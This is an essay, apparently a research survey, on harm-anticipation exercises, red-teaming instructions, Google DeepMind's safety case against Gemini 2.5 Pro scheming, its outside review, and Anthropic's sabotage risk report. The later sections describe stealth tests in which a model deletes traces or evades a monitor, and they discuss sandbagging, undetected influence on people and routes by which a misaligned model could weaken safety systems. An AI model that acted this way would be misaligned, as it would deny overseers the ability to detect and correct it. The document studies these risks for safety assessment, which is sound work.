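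The ratio of 4.5 is so large partly because the baseline group added almost nothing. The averages fit a baseline group of 13 people and a sticky group of 16, which would mean 4 new categories in the baseline group and 22 in the sticky group. The sticky group also had more room to improve because it had found fewer categories in the first task. Over both tasks, its members named 2.19 categories each, about 40% more than the baseline group's 1.54. That difference is a more realistic guide to what a company might gain, and it is still a good result for two short stories.

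Because the stories always came second, practice could explain some of the improvement over the first task, but not the difference between the two groups. More seriously, the researchers used the same published taxonomy to help choose harms for the sticky stories and to sort the harms that participants named, so the sticky stories directed people towards categories that counted in the results. The researchers don't report how many of the new harms participants took from a story.

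Participants' comments as they worked suggest that most weren't just copying the stories. One participant, who worked on code generation and thought the field did very little harm to society, spent two minutes on the first task and listed nothing. This participant called a sticky story "very implausible" but then agreed that a model can fit English too closely and so serve other codebases badly. By the end, the participant accepted that what had seemed "just tool issues" could count as responsible AI concerns. Only participants in the baseline group tried to copy a story straight into the form.

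Two months later, the team asked 25 of the participants whether they had changed anything, and nine replied. The six from the sticky group described changes such as recruiting a wider range of people for data collection or checking data for safety before training on it. None of the three from the baseline group had made a concrete change. Few studies of harm elicitation ask this question. However, people who had changed something were probably more likely to reply, and nobody verified their answers.

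### Earlier tools and a later one

The idea of pairing harms with the people affected comes from AHA!, a tool that Buçinca and colleagues presented in 2023. AHA! takes a description of a planned system and combines ways the system could go wrong with the people it could affect. Crowd workers and a language model then suggest possible harms for the resulting scenarios. Buçinca and colleagues interviewed nine responsible AI professionals, who found harms in the tool's output that they thought they would have missed.

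Farsight, which Wang and colleagues presented in 2024, offers the same kind of help early in building an application. While someone writes a prompt for a language model, Farsight shows reports of similar incidents and suggests uses, affected people and harms, which the user can edit. Wang and colleagues tested it with 42 people who build prototypes of such applications and found that they were better at identifying harms on their own after using it.

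Nahar and colleagues suspect that these tools work best for people who are already motivated. Their results fit this, because the five participants who turned out to be advocates of responsible AI did about equally well with either kind of story. A company that tests an exercise only on employees who already care about ethics may therefore learn little about how well it works for others.

Later work has looked more closely at which past incidents are useful for a new product. In *RiskLens*, Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) note that products in the same industry may carry different risks, while an incident in an unrelated industry may reveal a failure that a new product is prone to. Their tool compares a product with 2,034 recorded incidents on features such as its technology, setting and users. By default, it recommends five incidents, with a scenario for how something similar could happen again.

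When a language model compared these recommendations with those of a generic method, it preferred RiskLens's in 86.2% of cases. This test judged the quality of the recommendations, not what people do with them. In a separate study, 21 people familiar with AI used the tool, and their diagrams and comments suggested that they considered a wider range of risks. They also noticed that the comparison left out important things, such as vulnerable groups and existing safeguards, so Tang and colleagues added 13 features.

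A tool based on incident records has the same gaps as those records. For the discharge-letter assistant, RiskLens would probably find cases of leaked health data or wrong medical advice, but it would be less likely to suggest that excellent letters could overload family doctors.

### Telling stories about healthcare AI

*Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds on Klassen and Fiesler's work with *Black Mirror* stories, but the researchers gave people finished stories and counted the harms those people named. The team recruited 45 people, mostly with technical backgrounds, and divided them into three groups of 15. After a short lesson, everyone wrote part of a model card for a health product, describing at least two good uses and two bad ones. The products included a monitor for older people with dementia and an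 app that estimates carbohydrates from photos of meals.

The control group wrote its cards without reading any stories. The story-only group first read one story in which the product helped someone and one in which it did harm. The third group discussed such stories with AI agents playing a moderator and two experts, such as a doctor and a research scientist. The agents also asked open questions about what could go wrong and where.

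In one of Zhao and colleagues' example stories, a student hides her distress from an online therapist. Software analyses her face, classifies her slight smile as a sign of stability and reports a low risk of depression. The therapist trusts the score, doesn't ask about suicide and offers advice on managing time.

The three groups named similar numbers of harms, but the story groups named a wider range. In the control group, 79% of the harms fell into three types: damage to health or well-being, loss of a service or benefit, and privacy violations. These types made up 61% of the harms in the story-only group and 43% in the discussion group. Seven types came up only in the discussion group, including economic loss, cultural harm and violence that technology makes easier.

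Zhao and colleagues summarised this spread using Shannon entropy, a measure from information theory. If pᵢ is the share of harms in category i, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where the sum runs over every category that contains at least one harm. Suppose that a team names eight harms and there are four categories:

| Harms in each category | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|
| 8, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 4, 4, 0, 0 | 1 |
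| 4, 2, 1, 1 | 1.75 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 |

In the third row, the shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. They contribute 0.5, 0.5, 0.375 and 0.375, which add up to an entropy of 1.75. Entropy is zero when all the harms fall into one category and highest when they are spread evenly across the categories.

An entropy of H bits is easier to picture as 2^H equally common categories. For instance, 2 bits corresponds to four categories.

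| Group | Harms named | Types of harm | Entropy in bits | Equivalent number of equal types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 62 | 7 | 2.329 | 5.0 |
| Story only | 69 | 10 | 2.927 | 7.6 |
| Story with discussion | 68 | 17 | 3.701 | 13.0 |

Entropy has an advantage over a simple count of types, because a type mentioned only once adds very little to it. The discussion group's equivalent number is 13 rather than 17 because its harms were unevenly spread, with 11 mentions of the most common type and only one mention each of four others.

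Entropy measures only how harms are spread across categories, though, not whether they are real or severe. A team that listed eight imaginary harms, two in each category, would score the full 2 bits, while a team that listed eight real ways for the discharge-letter assistant to kill a patient with a wrong dose would score zero, because all eight fall in one category. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and treat breadth only as a sign of how widely people were thinking. Their figures also pool each group's harms, so fifteen people with one narrow worry each could produce a high score although none of them had thought broadly. The counts per person in the sticky-story experiment avoid this problem.

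All the differences in entropy have reported p-values below 0.001, but these mean little because the team repeatedly resampled its data, recalculated the entropy and ran t-tests on the results. Resampling more often makes such p-values smaller without adding any participants. The people who sorted the harms also agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so the counts for rare types are unreliable. The fall in the combined share of the three most common types, from 79% to 43%, is better evidence because it depends much less on how people classified the unusual cases. But with 15 people in each group, a repeat of the experiment could easily find a smaller change.

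### Instructions for attacking a model

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses. AI developers rely on it heavily, and its organisers must tell the testers what to look for. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked how much those instructions affect the results.

The researchers began by reviewing 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 of which used human testers and 190 of which were automated. The instructions differed in 13 ways, including how specific they were about the harm and whether they defined it. Their length ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words. Some only asked testers to make the AI behave badly, while others listed harms with criteria for each. Two teams testing the same model for the same kind of harm could therefore use instructions that had almost nothing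 in common.

The researchers then ran a simulation using five real sets of instructions that organisations such as Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had written for human testers. A language model rewrote each set in nine ways, naming harm to people's autonomy, physical harm or psychological harm at one of three levels of detail, which produced 45 versions. For each version, an AI agent made 100 attempts against each of five models. Of these 22,500 attempts, 20,812 gave usable results. A separate model judged whether each attempt had produced a harmful response.

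| Feature of the instructions | Share of attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Harm named broadly / more narrowly / very specifically | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

The effect of more detailed instructions varied by type of harm. For physical harm and harm to autonomy, the success rate fell steadily as instructions became more specific. The overall recovery at the highest level of detail came entirely from psychological harm, where the rate fell from 20.7% to 16.0% and then rose to 22.7%. An organiser can't assume that naming a risk more precisely will help testers find it.

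Examples and definitions both make a vague request more concrete, but they had opposite effects. Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to imitate, while a definition draws a boundary and may trigger a refusal. But they deliberately varied only the kind of harm and the level of detail. Whether a version had examples or definitions depended on which of the five original sets it came from, and those sets differed in many other ways. The evidence for the effects of detail is therefore stronger than the evidence for the effects of examples, although the effects of detail are smaller. They also measured length after the rewriting, so its effect is equally uncertain.

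The kind of harm named in the instructions affected an attack's success almost as much as the model under attack did. A typical change of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical change of model. A developer that reports few successful attacks may therefore have a safe model, or may have told its testers to pursue the wrong harms. For this reason, Feffer and colleagues want developers to publish their instructions alongside their results, or at least to describe them if publishing the wording would be dangerous.

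The study doesn't show how human teams respond to instructions, because all the attackers were AI agents. Most of the patterns recurred when the researchers used a more capable model as the attacker, but it was still a language model following written instructions. People get bored, talk to one another and know things from their own lives. They may also use a definition as a reminder of where to look, whereas an agent may refuse when given one.

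A success rate also doesn't measure harm coverage. An agent that imitates an example well might succeed 20 times with much the same harm, while one that succeeds less often might find five different kinds. Red-teamers look for bad behaviour by the model, so they would probably overlook David's lift, where the software worked as intended.

### Stance, information or time

The improvements could come from the stance an exercise gives people, the information it supplies or the extra time they spend on it. Stance explains less than one might expect. Both groups in the sticky-story experiment read about a system like their own hurting someone, so both were prompted to be pessimistic, but the baseline stories barely changed what people wrote. Every set of red-teaming instructions also asked for misbehaviour, but the results varied. Stance may have mattered more in the healthcare study, where one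 participant said the story "shifted my focus to the negative aspect of things". However, the control group also had to write about bad uses, so its stance wasn't purely optimistic.

Information may better explain the wider range of harms. A sticky story contains a harm and a victim that the reader may never have considered, and an AI agent playing a doctor can mention a risk that a computing student wouldn't know about. Zhao and colleagues also ran their study on 150 simulated participants, which were language models with invented biographies. The entropy of the harms they listed rose in the same order, from 1.841 to 2.208 to 3.159. Simulated participants have no boredom or reluctance to overcome, so extra material may be enough to widen a list of harms.

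If so, these exercises work partly by suggesting harms to people. A patient benefits whoever thinks of the harm, but the range of harms then depends on what the language model can suggest. It can write about lifts or depression in general, but only the staff know that a particular ward prints its letters before anyone has signed them.

Some participants seem to have had the information already. The sceptic who worked on code generation knew that models can favour English but hadn't thought of it as a harm. Six people in that study left the harms section blank in the first task. The five who then read sticky stories all listed harms in the second task, while the sixth, who read baseline stories, left it blank again. For people like these, a good story may work mainly by persuading them that the question is worth answering.

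Time is harder to separate from the other two. The sticky group spent twice as long on the second task as the baseline group, but it also found new categories about twice as fast (0.083 a minute against 0.037), so the extra time alone is unlikely to explain the whole gain. The sticky group also wasn't required to stay longer, and some of the extra time was probably due to interest in the stories. A manager who allows only ten minutes for the form could lose much of the benefit.

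In the healthcare study, sessions lasted 30–45 minutes in the control group, 40–50 in the story-only group and 45–55 in the discussion group. The story groups also saw five extra slides on using stories to think about harms and benefits. In the red-teaming simulation, by contrast, every version of the instructions got the same number of attempts, so extra effort can't explain the differences.

Researchers could separate these explanations by giving one group the stories and another a plain list of the same harms, with equal time to read and write. If the list worked just as well, the information in the stories would be the likely cause. If only the stories worked, the way they engage people would matter too.

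The healthcare materials could also be used to test how optimistic stories affect the harms people identify. Everyone in the story groups encountered both a success and a failure, so the study can't show which of them led participants to list a wider range of harms. Half the participants could instead read only the success and the other half only the failure before listing harms. For the maintenance software, the success story would describe a building where the busy lifts never break down, to test whether readers think to ask about the lift that few people use.

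## Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming and its outside review

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company's researchers argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, and they listed several doubts about their own argument. An outside team later spent three months looking for more. Both sets of doubts are public, so readers can compare those the company found itself with those the outside team added.

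### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) dates the structured safety case to the 1970s, when engineers first had to argue how a system's design and tests combined to make it safe. In the 1990s they began to organise these arguments around claims.

A claim is a statement about the system or its surroundings that could be true or false. Evidence is a test result, a record or some other observation. An argument explains why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, supports a larger claim. A safety case can be drawn as a tree with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

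Barrett and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a company claims it could detect a new kind of cyberattack that uses its model and take the model offline within seven days. The company supports this with three smaller claims about how long it would take to notice the attack, revise the safety case and shut the model down. These times add up to seven days only if each step starts as soon as the previous one ends, so the company has to state that as a separate "side-claim". The evidence for the shutdown time is a successful drill, with a side-claim that the drill resembled a real emergency.

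Critics can attack such an argument with three kinds of defeater:

- A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a real shutdown that took three weeks.
- An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence, for instance because someone filled in the records of the drill from memory.
- An undercutting defeater breaks the link between evidence and claim. The drill may have gone perfectly, but on a quiet afternoon that everyone knew about in advance.

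### How Assurance 2.0 divides the work

Assurance 2.0 is Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and testing safety cases. They want each step to be deductive where possible, so that the larger claim must be true if the smaller ones are. This forces people to write down assumptions they might otherwise leave out. For example, a developer who argues that a product is safe because she has dealt with every hazard on her list also needs evidence that the list is complete. For most AI products, completeness is probably the hardest claim to support, and an ordinary report might never mention it.

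Bloomfield and Rushby also want a systematic search for defeaters, including a counter-case that argues for the opposite of the main claim. The work is finished when no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Smaller doubts may remain if someone has examined them and deliberately accepted the risk.

Barrett and colleagues, who want developers to argue for safety as strongly as they can, suggest organising the search for defeaters in four stages:

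1. The company chooses a team with varied expertise to write the case.
2. The team regularly attacks its own argument, for example with a premortem on why the safety case failed.
3. Colleagues who did not help to write the case look for further defeaters.
4. Outsiders do the same.

The team revises the case after each round of criticism. Barrett and colleagues expect the biases of developers and challengers to cancel out, or at least substantially correct each other. This is plausible when the two sides err in opposite directions. But if neither side knows how hospital wards print their letters, or if both think of harm as a sudden catastrophe, arguing won't correct the mistake.

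### How small doubts add up

In the example about taking a model offline, 95% confidence in the whole requires about 99.3% confidence in each of seven components. These are three smaller claims supported by evidence, a side-claim for each piece of evidence, and the side-claim that there is no delay between steps. If the components are independent and each has the same probability p of being true, the probability that they are all true is p⁷.

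Barrett and colleagues also use a more cautious method that adds up the doubts about the seven components. If the doubt about each component is 1 − p, confidence in the whole is at least 1 − 7(1 − p). This lower bound holds even if the components are not independent, because the chance that at least one fails can't exceed the sum of their separate chances of failing.

| Confidence in each component | Confidence in the whole, if independent | Lower bound |
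|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48% | 30% |
| 95% | 70% | 65% |
| 99% | 93% | 93% |
| 99.3% | 95% | 95% |

If six components stay at 99.3% and a challenger lowers the seventh to 80%, confidence in the whole falls from 95% to about 77%.

The inputs to this calculation are uncertain, because it is hard to tell whether a claim about a future cyberattack deserves 99.3% or 97% confidence. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 safety practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of such calculations and only one had a positive view. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves recommend using the results only for comparisons, such as finding the part of an argument that most needs work. The calculation also assumes that every component of the argument is necessary. A company can reach higher confidence if it has several separate lines of support for the same claim, which is roughly what Google DeepMind tried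 to provide.

### Google DeepMind's argument

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind made the argument in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. Stealth here means the ability to get past oversight unnoticed. Situational awareness means knowing relevant facts about oneself and one's deployment, looking for more of them and using them to get something done. As Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the argument runs as follows:

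1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a top human and at least basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. Therefore it could not cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

This avoids the harder task of proving that the model has good goals. For the first step, Phuong and colleagues rely largely on a comparison with employees. They argue that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over their company, so a model under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as those people to do the same.

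For the second step, the researchers ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model has to find an opportunity for subversion, then alter or delete the traces and avoid detection. In another, it has to phrase prohibited content so that a monitoring system misses it. Most of the situational awareness tests check whether the model notices that it can't finish a task without changing a configuration file.

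Because the model needs both abilities, showing that it lacks either one is enough. If Google DeepMind were 90% sure that the model lacked stealth and 90% sure that it lacked awareness, and the two were independent, the company could be 99% sure that the model lacked at least one (1 − 0.1 × 0.1). The second line of support therefore raises overall confidence, unlike the components in the seven-part example, each of which lowers it.

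Phuong and colleagues then raised doubts about both steps. A model might be so much better than people at coding or hacking that it could do harm without being stealthy. It might act too fast for its overseers or have more opportunities than a human employee. Staff might check it less carefully than they check one another, because it produces too much code to review or checking costs money.

The researchers also doubted their tests. The tasks might be too difficult or too specific to show what the model could do elsewhere, and the human results used for comparison were few and noisy. The model might also have failed because they had not given it the right tools, or because it was sandbagging (performing badly on purpose).

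Sandbagging is especially damaging because a model that recognised the tests and wanted to look harmless could deliberately fail both the stealth tests and the awareness tests. The two results would then not be independent, and the 99% figure would be far too high.

Phuong and colleagues nevertheless concluded that their case would hold in the near future. The outside reviewers object that the developers neither estimated the remaining risk nor explained why it was acceptable. The developers did name serious problems, but motivated reasoning may have made those problems seem more acceptable to them.

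### Six people and three months

Six people carried out the outside review, each working about one day a week, for a total of roughly four person-months. They had experience in safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and model evaluation, though some had never worked on a safety case. The reviewers included Robin Bloomfield, who devised Assurance 2.0 with Rushby.

After studying the method, each reviewer read Google DeepMind's paper alone and wrote down their doubts. The team then examined exactly what the company was claiming. The paper did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers set their own threshold at more than $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant Google DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services that billions of people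 use.

Next they modeled the system that staff would use as eleven components, including the people who assign and approve work, the software that turns the language model into an agent, the agent's memory and tools, and the monitors that watch it. Google DeepMind's tests mainly covered one component, the language model itself.

The team then brainstormed "risk pathways", the routes by which an internally deployed model could cause severe harm, and developed four of them in detail:

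- A misaligned model weakens Google DeepMind's safety systems, and a later model exploits the weakness.
- Staff rely on AI so much that they lose the ability to oversee it.
- A misaligned model causes severe harm directly.
- An employee makes a mistake that lets a model cause harm, for example by giving it too much access.

In one scenario for the last pathway, a coding assistant changes the settings of a live service. The change passes the automatic checks, and a colleague approves it without seeing the danger. Under normal load, the new settings cause a chain of failures at Google Cloud, and payment companies, airlines and hospitals lose service. The reviewers judged stealth and situational awareness helpful but not necessary here, so the harm could happen even if Google DeepMind's test results are correct.

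The reliance pathway doesn't require misalignment either. Engineers start by giving the model small jobs such as writing tests for code. It does them well, so they give it larger jobs and check its work less, until nobody understands the software well enough to notice when something is wrong. The same kind of harm occurs when doctors stop reading discharge letters that are nearly always right. The reviewers, who were trying to show that the system was unsafe, found this harm by imagining that the model performed well.

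They used similar reasoning about how long the safety case would last. Planning, creativity and understanding what other people believe make a model more useful, but could also help it to deceive. Google DeepMind was therefore working to give its models abilities that would weaken the safety case.

### The developers' doubts and the reviewers' doubts

To list defeaters systematically, two reviewers each went through one branch of the argument and then criticised the other's work. Their list has 20 entries, ten of which they marked as doubts Google DeepMind had already named. The developers also seem to have thought of an eleventh, that the pass mark for situational awareness was arbitrary, since the reviewers elsewhere quote them calling thresholds "somewhat arbitrary".

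The remaining entries mostly concern the model's environment. A prompt might contain information that the model supposedly couldn't work out. Leaked passwords or overly generous permissions could make awareness unnecessary, and a model with little skill at hiding could get past monitors through a chain of harmless-looking actions. The developers' tests missed awareness that builds up over several sessions, and their paper gave no evidence that human reviewers and monitors would catch a scheming model.

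The first entry on the list is about the scope of Google DeepMind's main claim, which was that the model could not cause severe harm even if misaligned. Most of the paper discussed only harm from scheming, so someone who read only the claim would think the company had ruled out far more than it had examined.

So the developers were good at doubting their tests and their comparison with employees, but less good at seeing how people, tools and permissions could supply what the model lacked. De Miguel Velazquez found a similar gap in safety evaluations, which seldom examine how people and systems interact. One case can't show that developers in general share this weakness, and reviewers with different backgrounds might have raised different doubts. The count also gives equal weight to a noisy comparison group and a missing premise.

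### What failed tests can show

The reviewers also asked how strongly the test results supported Google DeepMind's conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend comparing how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. One measure they describe, for evidence E and claim C, is

[P(E | C) − P(E | not C)] / [P(E | C) + P(E | not C)].

The score is close to 1 for strong evidence and 0 for evidence that doesn't distinguish between the two possibilities. Suppose a model without stealth would fail a test 95% of the time, and a stealthy model doing its best would fail 10% of the time. A failure then scores 0.85 / 1.05, or about 0.81. If a stealthy model might sandbag, and so would fail 80% of the time, the same failure scores only 0.15 / 1.75, or about 0.09. These invented numbers show why the possibility of sandbagging matters so much, even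 if nobody has seen the model do it.

The review gives no such numbers because they would be too subjective. The reviewers concluded that the results moderately support the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the behaviour the tests measured, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks the abilities that would matter in use. Nine of the eleven awareness tests amount to the same test, so the reviewers estimated that Google DeepMind had about three distinct ones. They thought only two of the five stealth tests clearly supported the argument.

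The two reviewers who did this work found that it forced them to examine the evidence from several angles, but that the output was "not directly useful". They recommend it only if there is time.

### Three counter-cases

The reviewers wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case does not justify its conclusion. They therefore did not have to prove that Gemini would hurt anyone.

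In the first, they argued that the tests could not show that the model was incapable of scheming. They gave six reasons and considered any one sufficient if it was strong enough. Besides sandbagging and the narrow range of tests, they objected that testing a system from the outside can't provide the assurance expected in safety-critical industries, where the tolerable chance of failure may be around one in a billion. This objection is harder to answer than the others because Google DeepMind could write more varied tests but could hardly run enough of them to demonstrate a probability that small.

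The second was about human oversight. The reviewers built on the developers' own doubts and added that many copies of one model may fail in the same way at the same time. Overseers also get tired, ignore repeated alerts and trust machines too much. In Google DeepMind's tests, models influenced people's decisions without being detected 35–56% of the time.

In the third, the reviewers argued that testing a product is not enough unless the organisation behind it is also reliable. An updated model may differ from the one that passed the tests, a model used inside the company might interfere with the software that tests it, and someone needs the authority to stop a launch despite commercial pressure. The review acknowledges that such gaps reflect the state of the field more than a fault specific to Google DeepMind. They may also partly reflect what the company published, since Google could have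 strict rules for changing its software without describing them in a research paper.

### What the first reading had already found

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues say that the structured method enabled them to find important concerns, but an appendix to their review makes this less certain. When the six reviewers pooled the doubts from their first, unstructured reading, these already included many of the points they later developed. By then it was also clear to them that the safety case was incomplete.

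At the end of the project they went back to the first list and found four significant points that six weeks of structured work had not developed:

- Google DeepMind looked at whether the model could scheme, not at how likely it was to try.
- The argument treated scheming as something a model either can or can't do, although it might be partly able to.
- A model does not need stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively.
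- Google DeepMind presented the case as an argument that the model was unable to do harm, but it relied partly on human oversight to control the model.

The third point overlaps with several of the final defeaters, but a team that skipped the first reading might have missed the other three points.

The structured steps did add detail and proof, which make a doubt harder for a developer to dismiss. A reader could easily suspect on a first reading that the awareness tests are narrow, but would have to go through them to find that nine of the eleven are much the same. The reviewers also read the literature that the developers cite, and found that one paper used to show that a dangerous model needs situational awareness also describes alignment failures that don't require it.

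The review doesn't reproduce the first list in full, so it is impossible to tell how many entirely new concerns the structure produced. The first reading also wasn't a fair test of reviewing without a method, since everyone had just spent time learning Assurance 2.0. Reviewers who knew more about AI, its evaluation and safety engineering spotted more problems immediately, so experience seems to have mattered a great deal. A company with only a few days for a review might do best to have several experienced people read the case separately and compare notes. That would take far less than four person-months, though it would leave many of the doubts unproven.

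### Severe harm without stealth

The reviewers' most concrete objection was to the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. In its diagram, Google DeepMind cited threat modelling and examples as support for this premise, but the reviewers found neither in the paper. They proposed two counter-examples.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems worldwide. Estimated losses in the United Kingdom alone were $2 billion or more. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In each case, one bad change got past the usual checks and reached a powerful system, without anyone needing to hide anything.

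Only the CrowdStrike outage meets the reviewers' definition of severe harm, because Knight Capital lost less than half of $1 billion. One counter-example is enough to refute the premise as Google DeepMind worded it. But both events were accidents, and the developers were worried about a model that does harm on purpose. An accident shows that a disastrous change can pass the checks, but not how often a saboteur could find such a change and get it approved, since CrowdStrike presumably released many updates that crashed nothing.

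Google DeepMind could respond by narrowing the premise to deliberate harm. That would help with scheming, but the company would also have to narrow its main claim, and readers would know that it had not ruled out accidents. The reviewers also mention the French bank Société Générale, without giving details. It may be a better counter-example to this narrower premise, because a trader there deliberately concealed his bets.

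### Setting out to show that a system is unsafe

Throughout the review, the team tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy. They were following the advice of Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, and call this a powerful way to counter the confirmation bias of people who write safety cases. Colleagues may discount criticism from reviewers who were assigned to give it, but readers can check a written counter-case whether or not its writers believe it.

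Leveson is a prominent critic of safety cases. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) summarises two of her complaints: people who presume from the start that a system is safe look for evidence that confirms it, and they often write the case only after building the system. According to Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), Leveson (2011) suggested in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* that safety cases might do harm, even ignoring their cost. Habli and colleagues defend some uses of safety cases and reject the premise that people only write them at the end of development, but they find the concern about confirmation bias credible. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, goes further and reports research suggesting that it may be impossible to produce a safety case free of this bias.

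The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, explained in *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety* (2013) that fuel had leaked and a hot, exposed pipe had ignited it.

The Nimrod already had a safety case, which had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the inquiry's report as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. The people involved widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They collected old design documents to show that it was safe instead of looking for gaps in its safety, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. The inquiry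 concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft, in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

Haddon-Cave (2017) later told the nuclear industry that the case had produced a large amount of paper describing the aircraft as safe "when manifestly it was not". His inquiry had recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases". The new name would change the writer's stance, since it is hard to finish a risk case without naming a risk.

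The Nimrod inquiry is strong evidence that a long and expensive safety case can miss a fatal hazard. It is weaker evidence that aiming to prove safety was to blame, because the inquiry also found incompetence, complacency and cynicism. People who check old documents carelessly might look for new hazards carelessly too. The Ministry of Defence and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, could have challenged the work, but the inquiry found that they failed to ask intelligent questions, so their involvement was not enough to make up for its flaws.

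Barrett and colleagues cite a more encouraging example in their paper on confidence. Outside reviewers of a missile defence system found that it could launch a missile by accident. Someone involved in the review attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers' different mindset, as they were not strongly inclined to confirm that the system was safe. But reviewers who were new to the system or had different expertise might have found the flaw even without that mindset.

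Some engineers doubt that the bias is as serious as Leveson suggests. In a mailing-list discussion, a colleague reported Leveson's view that safety cases lead regulators to adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence. Ladkin (2014), in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs for the US regulator don't then suffer from this bias "in spades". The question is fair, but their success could also be due to strict standards and long experience, neither of which exists yet for frontier AI.

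Leveson's broadest claim is that some industries that adopted safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson calls this a "bold statement" in *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, a review of Leveson's paper. The claim is harder to assess because offshore drilling is dangerous with or without safety cases, so a higher accident rate there doesn't show that safety cases raised it.

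An adversarial mindset also won't help if nobody acts on the hazards people find. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* notes that in a surprisingly large number of accidents, someone had detected the unsafe conditions beforehand.

### Limits of the outside review

The reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind. The company clarified its main claim before the project started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports have worked more closely with Anthropic. With more contact, this team might have dropped some objections after a short explanation, or found worse problems in documents it never saw. The review contains no report of Google DeepMind changing its model, oversight or safety case as a result.

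There was no control group either. All six reviewers used the same method and tried to show that the system was unsafe, so nobody can separate the effect of that stance from the effects of expertise, time or Assurance 2.0. Bloomfield helped to create the method and Barrett had already recommended it in 2025, so both have an interest in finding that it works. A stronger test would give the same safety case to several teams of similar experience, ask some to show that the system is unsafe and others to judge the case, and have outsiders rate the flaws each team finds.

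The reviewers counted harm as severe only if it came from a single incident, which excluded slow damage. Incident databases often exclude it too. Near the end of their analysis, the reviewers mentioned that AI could help extract information from Google's enormous stores of personal data and so erode privacy and democratic norms, but they left this for further investigation.

It is also unclear whether the safety case informed any decision. Google DeepMind cited it in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but described its approach to misalignment as exploratory in its safety framework. The reviewers judged the paper by the standards for a real deployment decision. The missing list of hazards and the vague description of the deployment are serious gaps if the paper helped to justify using the model, but much easier to excuse if it was only research.

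Google DeepMind intended the conclusions of its safety case to cover only the model's immediate successors within four months, so the case had probably expired well before the review appeared in April 2026. Even if the reviewers had started on the day Google DeepMind published the case, their three months of work would have left the company about one month to act on what they found.

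## Anthropic's risk reports and their internal review

Anthropic has given its critics more material than Google DeepMind gave the reviewers of its safety case, who worked mostly from what that company had published. In 2025 four authors wrote a report on whether Anthropic's Claude models might commit sabotage, and Anthropic asked a team of its own researchers and an outside organisation to criticise the drafts. It published the report and both reviews that October and has issued more risk reports since.

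### What the pilot report claimed

Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments on catastrophic risk, Anthropic had promised to assess the risks from misaligned models once its models passed a certain level of ability. None had passed it by summer 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner, Roger and Karnofsky, 2025) was a practice run, meant to find gaps in the company's safety strategy and try out a review process before anything depended on it.

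Anthropic (2025) called its document a risk report because it describes the existing level of risk rather than claiming to have met a fixed standard. The Nimrod inquiry had recommended a similar change of name for safety cases. The new name seems to have changed the writers' stance very little, since the report begins by arguing that Anthropic's models "do not pose a significant risk" of sabotage.

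By sabotage the authors mean misaligned actions that a model takes by itself and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They leave out deliberate misuse by people. They concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was very low but not completely negligible, and based this largely on three claims:

1. Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially if it has to work alone for more than tens of minutes.
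2. On complex tasks, it can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when someone tells it to.
3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one interaction to the next.

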